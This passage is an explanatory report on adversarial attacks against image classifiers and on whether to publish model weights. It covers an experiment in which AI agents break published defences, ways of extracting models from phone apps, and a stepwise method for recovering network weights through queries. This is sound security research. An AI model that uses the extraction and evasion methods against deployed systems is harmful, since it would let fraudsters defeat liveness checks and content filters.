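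The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same images and budgets for every model in a category. This makes results from different papers comparable and exposes many cases of gradient masking. But AutoAttack is the same for every model, so a defence with unusual components may pass it but fail against an adaptive attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack, as under any attack, is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

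### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested how well AI agents could carry them out against 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if the agent reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unperturbed images.

In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published defences, the most of any agent tested. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but did worse on the published code. The attempts cost between about 50 cents and four dollars per defence. Agents often failed because they couldn't get the research code to run or calculate a usable gradient through it. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow. Many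 of these defences therefore survived because their code was awkward to work with, which would not stop a determined person for long.

In a later version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences. The best combination of agents broke 37% of them, and 87% of the simplified defences. These scores are from 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since, so current ones would probably break more. In *Claudini*, a related experiment on language models, agents given more than 30 earlier attack methods devised new ones that worked better than any of them. A developer who publishes a model with an untested defence should therefore expect people without specialist skills to be able to attack it.

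### How robust are the best models?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks. The table gives averages for each category, followed by the most robust model's results. The gap is the difference in clean accuracy between the robust models and ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy | Most robust model: clean / robust |
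|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

Adversarial training clearly works, since a competent attack at these budgets reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero. But even on CIFAR-10, an attacker with the weights can make the most robust model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. At half the budget, the rate is similar for the most robust ImageNet model. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its most robust model misclassifies more than half the pictures under attack.

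The gaps in clean accuracy are approximate. For about half the models, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published a result for the exact one. All 30 ImageNet comparisons use the exact design, but the ordinary networks were trained with an older recipe, so a well-trained network of the same design would probably widen the gap. The best ordinary ImageNet model of any design reaches 91.0%, over 12 points more than the most robust one. The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time, though. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

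The newest model on the list is from 2024, and the list omits at least one better result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 for the largest model in the AdvXL family. Malik and colleagues later built AdvXL encoders into LLaVA. Papers from 2026 often test new training methods on much smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) improves a ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks on CIFAR-10 by 4.99%, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent methods on networks of about that size, where the earlier methods reach around 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Tests on small networks take little compute and are useful for comparing training methods, but their results are far below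 the records.

These averages may also hide pictures that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller looked for such pictures by relabelling 1% of a network's training set, choosing pictures that seemed close to a change of label. After adversarial training, a perturbation of at most 8/255 restored the original label for 91.10% of the relabelled pictures that the network had learned. A standard attack with the same limit succeeded on only 36.82% of the ordinary pictures that the network had classified correctly. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the attack on a relabelled picture only had to bring back the label that fitted it, and a normal attacker can't relabel the training data. It still shows that a network with a decent average can be very weak on individual pictures, which an attacker with the weights can search for.

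So no image classifier tested so far is robust enough to make its weights useless to an attacker, even at the standard budgets.

### What more data and computing power buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 to find out whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They used image generators to produce the extra training pictures, and fitted the results with formulas of this kind:

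$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $L$ is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

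The formulas helped the researchers use computing power more efficiently. Their best network trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the best network. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate could easily be wrong because it extends a trend almost a billionfold, and better training methods would change it, but it suggests that scaling up the 2024 method won't be enough.

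The researchers suspected that the limit near 90% had to do with the test. Three of them looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures their best network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the misclassified pictures invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of those, the attack had made the picture look like a different object, and most of the viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

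This was a very small study, and the viewers were researchers with a stake in the result. If its finding is correct, some of the remaining failures matter less than the scores suggest. An attacker sometimes has to change what people see to fool a robust network, and an advertiser has little use for a banned picture that no longer shows the banned object. But the network still failed on about a fifth of the pictures that remained recognisable.

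Wang and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points by scaling up adversarial training. They increased the largest adversarially trained model from about 200 million weights to a billion, and the largest training set from about a million images to more than a billion. To limit computation, they trained first on reduced images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller model, using reduced images cut computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

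Ordinary training on more data seems to help much less. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 models, most without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. The attacks were visible changes such as coloured shapes, blur and artistic styles, and none used the weights.

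The most resistant model in that study was a version of DINOv2, which the attacks fooled only 10.3% of the time. Attackers with full access to the weights had success rates of up to 62% against the AI-image detectors built on DINOv2. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that resistance to ordinary changes is not good evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish.

### Changes that the training did not cover

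Adversarial training minimises the loss only for perturbations within the chosen limit. Attackers can make larger perturbations or put a sticker on part of the picture.

Training against one kind of perturbation can give some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against L-infinity perturbations, then tested it with L2 and L1 attacks. Its robust accuracy was about 14 points higher under L2 attacks and 13 points higher under L1 attacks than the best earlier results for models trained in the same way. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that the network's design also matters. Replacing the first step of a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers improved robustness to the attacks used in training, and improved it even more against other kinds.

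Larger perturbation budgets are a more serious problem. In Malik and colleagues' tests, LLaVA with the AdvXL-G encoder lost more than half of its caption score at 8/255, twice the budget used for AdvXL's ImageNet record.

Training a classifier on visible changes can also protect it against a surprisingly narrow range of them. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The training made the network robust to new arrangements of the shapes, but not to new colours. People recognised the objects more than 93% of the time, even under the strongest patterns tested. A developer can add more colours to the training data, but an attacker who has the published model can keep trying patterns until one works.

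### Guarantees instead of tests

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the model's answer for a particular image. The proof holds even if the attacker has the weights, knows the defence and invents a new attack, so certified defences are closest to what a developer would need to publish the weights safely.

The best-known method for large photographs is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier $f$, make many copies of the picture, and add different random noise to each. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

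$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve for each colour value, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the noisy copies of the new picture are spread over nearly the same region as those of the old one. The share of copies with each label can therefore change only so much. Let $p_A$ be the share for the most common label, and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's L2 length is less than

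$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so it gives 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon". The guaranteed radius is then

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big)=0.64.$$

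In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.3 reduces the panda share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the label may change. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$ than these shares.

A perturbation of length 0.64 can change one colour value by 163 of 255 brightness steps, but if the attacker spreads it over the whole picture, each value changes very little. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length 6.09, almost ten times the guaranteed radius. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee covering the given radius.

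| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

Even at a radius of 3, about half the length of a full 4/255 perturbation, the guarantee covers only 12% of photographs. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the pictures harder to classify, so clean accuracy falls. The method is also slow, because the classifier has to label many noisy copies of every picture. The developer can only estimate from a sample what share of noisy copies would get each label, so a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Using more copies can make this chance as small as the developer likes.

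These 2019 results aren't directly comparable with the scores on RobustBench, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's real robustness at a given perturbation budget, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Other certification methods calculate limits on what each layer can output, or check exactly whether any perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier. In 2019, none of them could handle networks large enough for ImageNet.

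### Do robust models make better tools for attackers?

A robust model is harder to fool than an ordinary one, but publishing it could put other people's models at greater risk, because perturbations computed on FARE, the hardened version of CLIP, also worked well against CLIP itself. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs with free adversarial training and compared some of them with ordinary versions as surrogates for transfer attacks. They computed perturbations on four small networks of each kind and tested them on eight larger ones of each kind, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the target models' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

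| Perturbations computed on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which agrees with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If a network doesn't rely on fragile patterns, an attacker has to change sturdier ones, which other networks are likely to use too.

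The danger depends on the target. Switching to a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary models, which most products still use, by only about 6 points, but lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by 35 points. The perturbation budget was twice the usual 8/255, so the differences may be smaller in more realistic attacks. Publishing a robust model therefore seems to put other robust models at the greatest risk, including any that the developer keeps private.

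## How much protection does keeping weights private give?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which users can easily change, should have to stay secret. Security engineers still teach this as Kerckhoffs's principle and criticise designs that break it as "security through obscurity".

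For classifiers, the principle means that a developer should plan for an attacker who has the weights, and should never rely on secrecy as the only defence. Secrecy may still make attacks slower or less reliable. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) accepts both that obscurity is not enough on its own and that attackers do better the more they know.

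Model weights work poorly as a secret key because they are hard to replace after a leak. Someone can replace a leaked cipher key in seconds, but a developer whose weights leak has to train a new network, which will share many of the old one's weaknesses. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD perturbations made a freshly trained network give the chosen wrong label about half the time. The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether the weights stay secret and on how much worse attackers do without them.

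### Models inside phone apps

Many companies that don't publish their weights still send them to every customer, because their apps run the model on the phone. Running the model there keeps users' pictures off the company's servers and works without an internet connection. But anyone can download an Android app and unpack its files.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored the models without encryption. Google Play had the lowest share of apps that encrypted their models, at 26%.

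Encryption doesn't fully protect a model, because the app has to decrypt the model to use it, which leaves a readable copy in the phone's memory. Sun and colleagues ran 82 apps on their own phones and used a common inspection tool to copy the memory, usually just before the app released it. They got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of those (62%, although they report 66%). Some of the other apps required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region, which would not stop an attacker who lives there.

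Developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so the recovered models affected 347 apps. Adding the 602 apps that had no encryption brings the total to 949 of the 1,468, or about 65%. In 81 apps, the same model checked for "liveness", meaning whether the camera sees a real person or a photograph. An attacker who extracts that model from any one of these apps can compute perturbations against all of them. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) similarly warns that an attacker who opens one device can use its model to attack others.

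A later test suggests that unprotected models are still common. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them. They could read 48.81% of the models, and 33.83% of the distinct models, straight from the package. More elaborate methods did worse. When they tried Sun and colleagues' memory-copying tool on 10 encrypted models, it recovered none completely, partly because of the same registration problems. Encryption therefore hinders attackers somewhat, but many developers don't use it.

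A stronger option is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that other software can't read. But code running there can't easily use the phone's graphics chip, which 54% of the apps that Sun and colleagues studied used to speed up their models. When the researchers warned 12 companies about the leaks, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

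### What attackers gain from an extracted model

An extracted model file contains the weights, but the attacker may not be able to use it to calculate gradients straight away. TensorFlow Lite, Google's widely used software for phones, only runs models forwards. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, wrote a program that converts TensorFlow Lite files into a format that supports gradient calculation. It converted 226 of the 244 models they had extracted from Google Play apps, while existing tools could convert only 16.

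They then attacked nine image classifiers, including ones for birds, plant diseases and skin cancer. One attack used the converted weights, and the other used a surrogate, a similar public model that they fine-tuned for the same task. Both attacks used PGD with the same perturbation sizes, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of how much the weights help an attacker. The table shows average success rates over the nine classifiers, with perturbation size measured by the L2 norm.

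| Goal and perturbation size | With the weights | Through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 0.1 | 51% | 5% |
| Any wrong label, 1.0 | 99% | 17% |
| Chosen wrong label, 0.1 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Chosen wrong label, 1.0 | 91% | 3% |

In their summary, Zhou and colleagues compare success rates of 89% with an ImageNet classifier's weights and 10% without them, but the attack with the weights used a perturbation size of 0.01 and the attack through the surrogate used 1.0. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) repeats both rates without mentioning this difference. When both attacks use a size of 1.0, the rates are 99.65% with the weights and 10.23% without them.

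The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of having the weights, because plain PGD transfers poorly. Newer transfer attacks such as OPS work far better against unfamiliar networks and would presumably narrow the gap, at least for attackers who accept any wrong label.

Research so far gives companies little help in defending models on phones against adversarial examples. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of attacks on such models and 44 studies of defences. About a third of the attack studies dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defence studies did. Half of the defence studies focused on protecting the developer's intellectual property.

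### Apple's NeuralHash and Tesla's driver assistance

Large companies with strong security teams have also failed to keep their neural networks private. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before people uploaded them to iCloud. The phone would use NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit code. Lightly edited copies of a picture should get the same code, so Apple could compare each code with those of known images.

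NeuralHash matches images rather than classifying them, but an attacker can use its gradient in much the same way. They can alter a harmless picture until its code matches one on the list, or alter a banned picture until its code changes. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer found the network in a version of iOS already on people's phones and published instructions for converting it to a standard format. Hours later, a researcher posted an image that looked like grey static but had the same code as a photograph of a dog.

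Apple replied that this was not the final version. It also said that nobody would review an account until it had about 30 matches, and that a separate matching system on Apple's servers would check those matches. Apple kept that system secret, but only as an additional defence, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. This defence was never tested in use because Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

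Tencent's Keen Security Lab had done something similar to a car in 2019. Its researchers took control of the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla Model S and studied the networks on it, one of which turned on the wipers when it detected rain. They made an image that started the wipers without rain when shown on a screen in front of the car. They also put three small stickers on the road. The car detected these as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane.

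Tesla said it had already fixed the main software flaw behind the break-in and that a driver could take over at any time. Getting into the car's computer took far more skill than unpacking an app. A company can fix a flaw like this one, but it can't take back a copy of the weights that somebody has already made.

### Copying a model through its answers

If a model runs only on the company's servers, an attacker has no file to take the weights from. They can still try to build a copy from the model's answers, which is called model extraction. A query attack needs new queries for each picture, but a good copy would let the attacker compute perturbations for any number of pictures without querying the original model again.

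*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes three goals for an attacker who copies a model. A copy with high task accuracy does the job as well as the original. A copy with high fidelity also makes the same mistakes, and a functionally equivalent copy gives the same output for every possible input. Fidelity matters most to an attacker looking for adversarial examples, because they need to know where the original goes wrong.

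For simple models, extraction can be a matter of solving equations. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability $p$. Undoing the conversion gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b.$$

The attacker chose the picture, so they know every $x_j$, and the service returns $p$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and $n+1$ suitable queries are enough to find all the weights and the constant $b$. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 150,529 queries, the same number needed to estimate one gradient by changing one value at a time.

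Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service in this way with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on another service, BigML, with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, so they didn't steal anyone's model, but they used the same public interfaces as paying customers. With the probabilities hidden, they could still match more than 99% of the answers for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

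#### Deep networks

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tried to copy a much larger classifier with 193 million weights, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They sent it the 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures and trained a new network on its outputs. On a lenient measure that considers the top five labels for each picture, their best copy matched the original 96.24% of the time.

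A network of the same design agreed with the target 95.11% of the time after training on ImageNet's public labels, without any queries. The 1.3 million queries therefore improved agreement by only about one percentage point. For a transfer attack, a copy made with those queries may be little better than an ordinary surrogate.

Copies also agree with the original less often on adversarial examples than on ordinary pictures. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothes, using the original's training pictures and settings but different random choices. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary pictures, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples made against the original. When the copies also used the same random choices, agreement on adversarial examples rose only to 73.6%, because of tiny differences in how the graphics chip did its calculations.

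They had much more success with small networks by recovering the weights directly. Suppose a network has a single hidden layer, and one of its scores is

$$z(x)=\sum_i a_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i)+c.$$

Each hidden unit $i$ is "off" when $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ is negative and "on" when it is positive. While no unit switches, the score changes at a constant rate as the attacker moves the input along a straight line. The attack uses the points where that rate changes:

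1. The attacker sends inputs along a line and finds each point where the slope changes, which means that one hidden unit has just switched.
2. Near that point, they measure how much the slope changes in the direction of each pixel. For pixel $j$, the change is $\pm a_iw_{ij}$.
3. They divide the result for one pixel by the result for another. The unknown $a_i$ cancels, which gives the ratio of the two weights except for its sign. More queries determine the signs.
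4. After doing this for every hidden unit, they find the remaining weights by solving linear equations.

The attacker needs only the ratios, because doubling every weight leading into a hidden unit and halving those leading out doesn't change the network's answers.

Copying a digit classifier with 100,000 weights this way took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.98% of the test pictures. Jagielski and colleagues combined the method with ordinary training to copy networks with up to 400,000 weights, although agreement on the largest fell to 99.31%. The perturbations they made by running PGD on these copies transferred to the originals every time, so a copy this close is as useful to an attacker as the original weights.

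However, the attack needs raw scores with about 16 significant digits, far more than a service has to give out. It also worked only for networks with one hidden layer, because in deeper networks, small errors in the first layer grow in later layers. Jagielski and colleagues also constructed networks with $3k$ hidden units that no attacker can copy exactly without about $256^k$ queries when the inputs are ordinary 8-bit pictures. With 30 hidden units, that is over $10^{24}$ queries. They designed these networks to be hard to copy, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks are equally safe.

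An attacker with physical access to the hardware may be able to infer weights from signals such as power consumption. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* reviews these attacks and finds practical limitations, which its experiments on a commercial AI chip confirm. So a company that keeps a large network on its own servers and returns only labels or rounded scores has a reasonable chance of keeping the exact weights secret from its customers.

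### How attackers do without the weights

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks using 181 image classifiers, some of them ordinary networks and the others defended models from RobustBench. They used 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. On ImageNet, they targeted 68 undefended and 17 defended models with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The table shows the targets' average error rates on ImageNet, including mistakes on pictures the models would have misclassified without any attack. The middle columns average over all nine attacks, and the last column shows the most successful combination of attack and surrogate.

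| Target models | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate | Most successful combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% | 71.1% |
| Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% | 36.5% |

Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer from transfer attacks than they are. (The table shows the defended surrogate of middling robustness. The most robust one raised the defended targets' average error slightly further, to 32.7%.)

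Secrecy does little to protect an undefended model here, since the best transfer attack makes it misclassify most pictures. With the weights, an attacker could expect to raise the error rate to nearly 100%. Secrecy protects defended models more. At the same budget of 4/255, the 30 defended ImageNet models that Bunzel compared had an average error rate of 53.3% when the attacker had the weights. The best transfer attack in Fenaux and colleagues' study reached 36.5%.

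The two groups of models are not the same, so the difference of about 17 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the protection secrecy adds. Both groups come from RobustBench, though, and have similar error rates without an attack (26.9% for Bunzel's and 28.3% for Fenaux and colleagues'). On these figures, the best transfer attack caused about a third as many extra errors as an attack that used the weights.

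By the same figures, a good defence seems to protect a model more than secrecy does. An undefended model with secret weights had an error rate of 71.1% under the best transfer attack, while a defended model with published weights had an error rate of 53.3%. A defended model with secret weights had an error rate of 36.5%, so a developer who uses adversarial training still gains something from keeping the weights private.

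These results apply to attackers who submit each picture once and accept any wrong label. An attacker who can query the target repeatedly could do much better, since some query attacks fool undefended ImageNet classifiers on nearly every picture. The surrogates and targets were mostly trained on the same public datasets, so transfer might be harder against a company that trains on its own pictures.

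### The cost of revealing a defence

Fenaux and colleagues also used their results to ask whether a developer should reveal that a model has a defence. They treat this as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. The attacker wants the highest possible error rate, and the defender wants the lowest. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger transfer attacks, the error rates on ImageNet are:

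| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose in secret, each side's best choice depends on the other's. If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will use a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41% instead of 30.01%. But against that surrogate, the defender would do slightly better with an undefended model, at 34.84%. If the defender switches, the attacker will switch to an undefended surrogate and raise the error rate to 58.16%, so the defender will want to return to the defended model.

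The solution is for both sides to choose at random, with the right odds. Let $q$ be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The defender sets $q$ so that the attacker does equally well with either surrogate:

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q=6.40/29.72$, or 21.5%. The attacker likewise chooses the probability $p$ of using an undefended surrogate so that the defender does equally well with either model:

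$$58.16p+34.84(1-p)=30.01p+36.41(1-p).$$

This gives $p=1.57/29.72$, or 5.3%. Substituting $q$ into either side of the first equation gives an expected error rate of 36.07%. These values of $p$ and $q$ are the game's mixed equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own odds.

Now suppose the defender has to reveal which kind of model it uses before the attacker chooses. The error rate would be 58.16% with an undefended model and 36.41% with a defended one, so the defender uses the defended model. Revealing the choice raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%.

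In a version of the game where the attacker can also choose among all nine attacks, the defender's loss from transparency falls to 0.18 points on ImageNet and disappears on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security, but these effects are tiny. They also depend on a narrow difference in the table, since the defender benefits from sometimes using an undefended model only because 34.84 is lower than 36.41. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the figures are 29.82 and 29.47, so the defender should always use a defended model and loses nothing by revealing it. A different sample of models might well remove the effect on ImageNet too.

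The transparent defender's disadvantage also comes from the game's rule that it can't choose at random. A developer could announce that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time and keep secret only which kind is in use today. Knowing the odds wouldn't help the attacker, because at those odds both surrogates give 36.07%.

Most importantly, the game measures the effect of revealing whether a model has a defence, not the effect of releasing its weights. In both versions, the attacker has to use a surrogate model. If the developer published the defended model, the attacker could use its actual gradient, and the relevant comparison would be between 36.4% and the 53.3% average for Bunzel's models. That difference of 16.9 points is about fifty times the 0.34-point difference in the game.

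### Are attacks with the weights unrealistic?

Fenaux and colleagues left out attacks that use the target's own weights because they consider them unrealistic against most real systems. They write that model parameters are "usually closely guarded secrets", but they cite no evidence, and the studies of phone apps contradict the claim for a large group of products.

Sun and colleagues also found 1,341 apps that send data to a remote model run by Google, Amazon or the Chinese company Baidu, compared with 1,468 that have models on the phone. Most of the remote models dealt with speech or language, and the researchers found none in a security-critical role. Face recognition and liveness checks ran on the phone, so the models in that sample that a fraudster would most want to fool were among the easiest to obtain. The count leaves out companies that run models on their own servers, so it can't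 be used to estimate what share of all deployed models are on users' devices.

The claim also leaves out products that contain published weights, such as a public safety filter that a platform runs unchanged or a private classifier built on a public vision encoder. A company can't keep the published weights secret, however well it guards its servers.

The claim is more convincing for a model that a company trained itself and runs only on its own servers, such as a platform's upload filter. Stealing its weights would probably take a break-in or a dishonest employee, and most people who want to post a banned picture can't arrange either. They would have to rely on queries, transfer attacks, or simple edits like the ones advertisers already use.

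## What is lost by keeping weights private, and how should the choice be made?

Keeping weights private makes some attacks harder, but it also keeps them from people who would use them to test the model, build on it or run it themselves. A developer can't give the weights to all of these people without also giving them to attackers, because anyone can download a published file.

### What publication makes possible

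For adversarial perturbations, the most important benefit of publishing weights is outside testing. Testers need gradients for the same reason attackers do, and a test without them can make a weak defence look strong. RobustBench can compare defended models under AutoAttack only because their developers shared the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that published weights let testers use the same tools as real attackers. Some of them have an interest in the question because they work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a wider pool of testers makes finding a harmful flaw more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

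Weights aren't enough for every kind of test. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that researchers also need the training data to trace how a bias passes from it into the model. But published weights let others repeat an experiment years later, which they often can't do with private models because companies regularly retire them.

Publishing weights also helps the many companies that can't afford large-scale adversarial training. They can download a robust encoder instead, as Malik and colleagues did when they built AdvXL into LLaVA. Attackers can download it too, and it may work well as a surrogate for attacking other robust models.

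Many users want to run a model on their own machines. A hospital that classifies photographs of skin may not be allowed to send them to an outside company, and a factory that inspects products by camera may have no reliable internet connection. With the weights, both can keep their pictures on site and fine-tune the model on them.

Publishing weights also makes users less dependent on the supplier. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody can take a published model away from a user who has the hardware to run it. By contrast, US export controls temporarily cut off access to two of Anthropic's private models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in 2026. Users' independence is only partial, since most still rely on someone else to train the next model.

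Kapoor and colleagues also expect openness to make products more varied, because developers can customise an open model more freely. When many products depend on the same component, a single flaw can put them all at risk. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, for example, were serious because so many devices used Intel and ARM-based processors. This benefit of openness is doubtful for image classifiers, because many products share a few public encoders and light fine-tuning may leave an encoder's weaknesses in place.

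### Perturbations that protect people

Some people use perturbations to protect their own pictures. Fawkes, a program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, slightly alters portraits before their owner posts them online. A face-recognition system trained on the altered portraits should fail to recognise the person in ordinary photographs. Glaze, from the same university, alters artists' work so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Both programs need the weights of some vision model to compute the changes, and both rely on those changes transferring to the models that companies use.

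The protection may not last long. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a picture's owner can choose the perturbation only once, while a company can store the picture and wait for a better model. The paper shows that newer models could defeat Fawkes without any special effort, and that a company with access to Fawkes could train a model to resist it. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) shows that simple methods, such as enlarging the picture with ordinary upscaling software, can defeat Glaze and similar tools.

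These tools are therefore a weak argument for publishing weights, and attackers can use them too. In the 2023 edition of their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues warn that programs written to help artists spoil training data could do widespread damage if used maliciously.

### What a developer gives up

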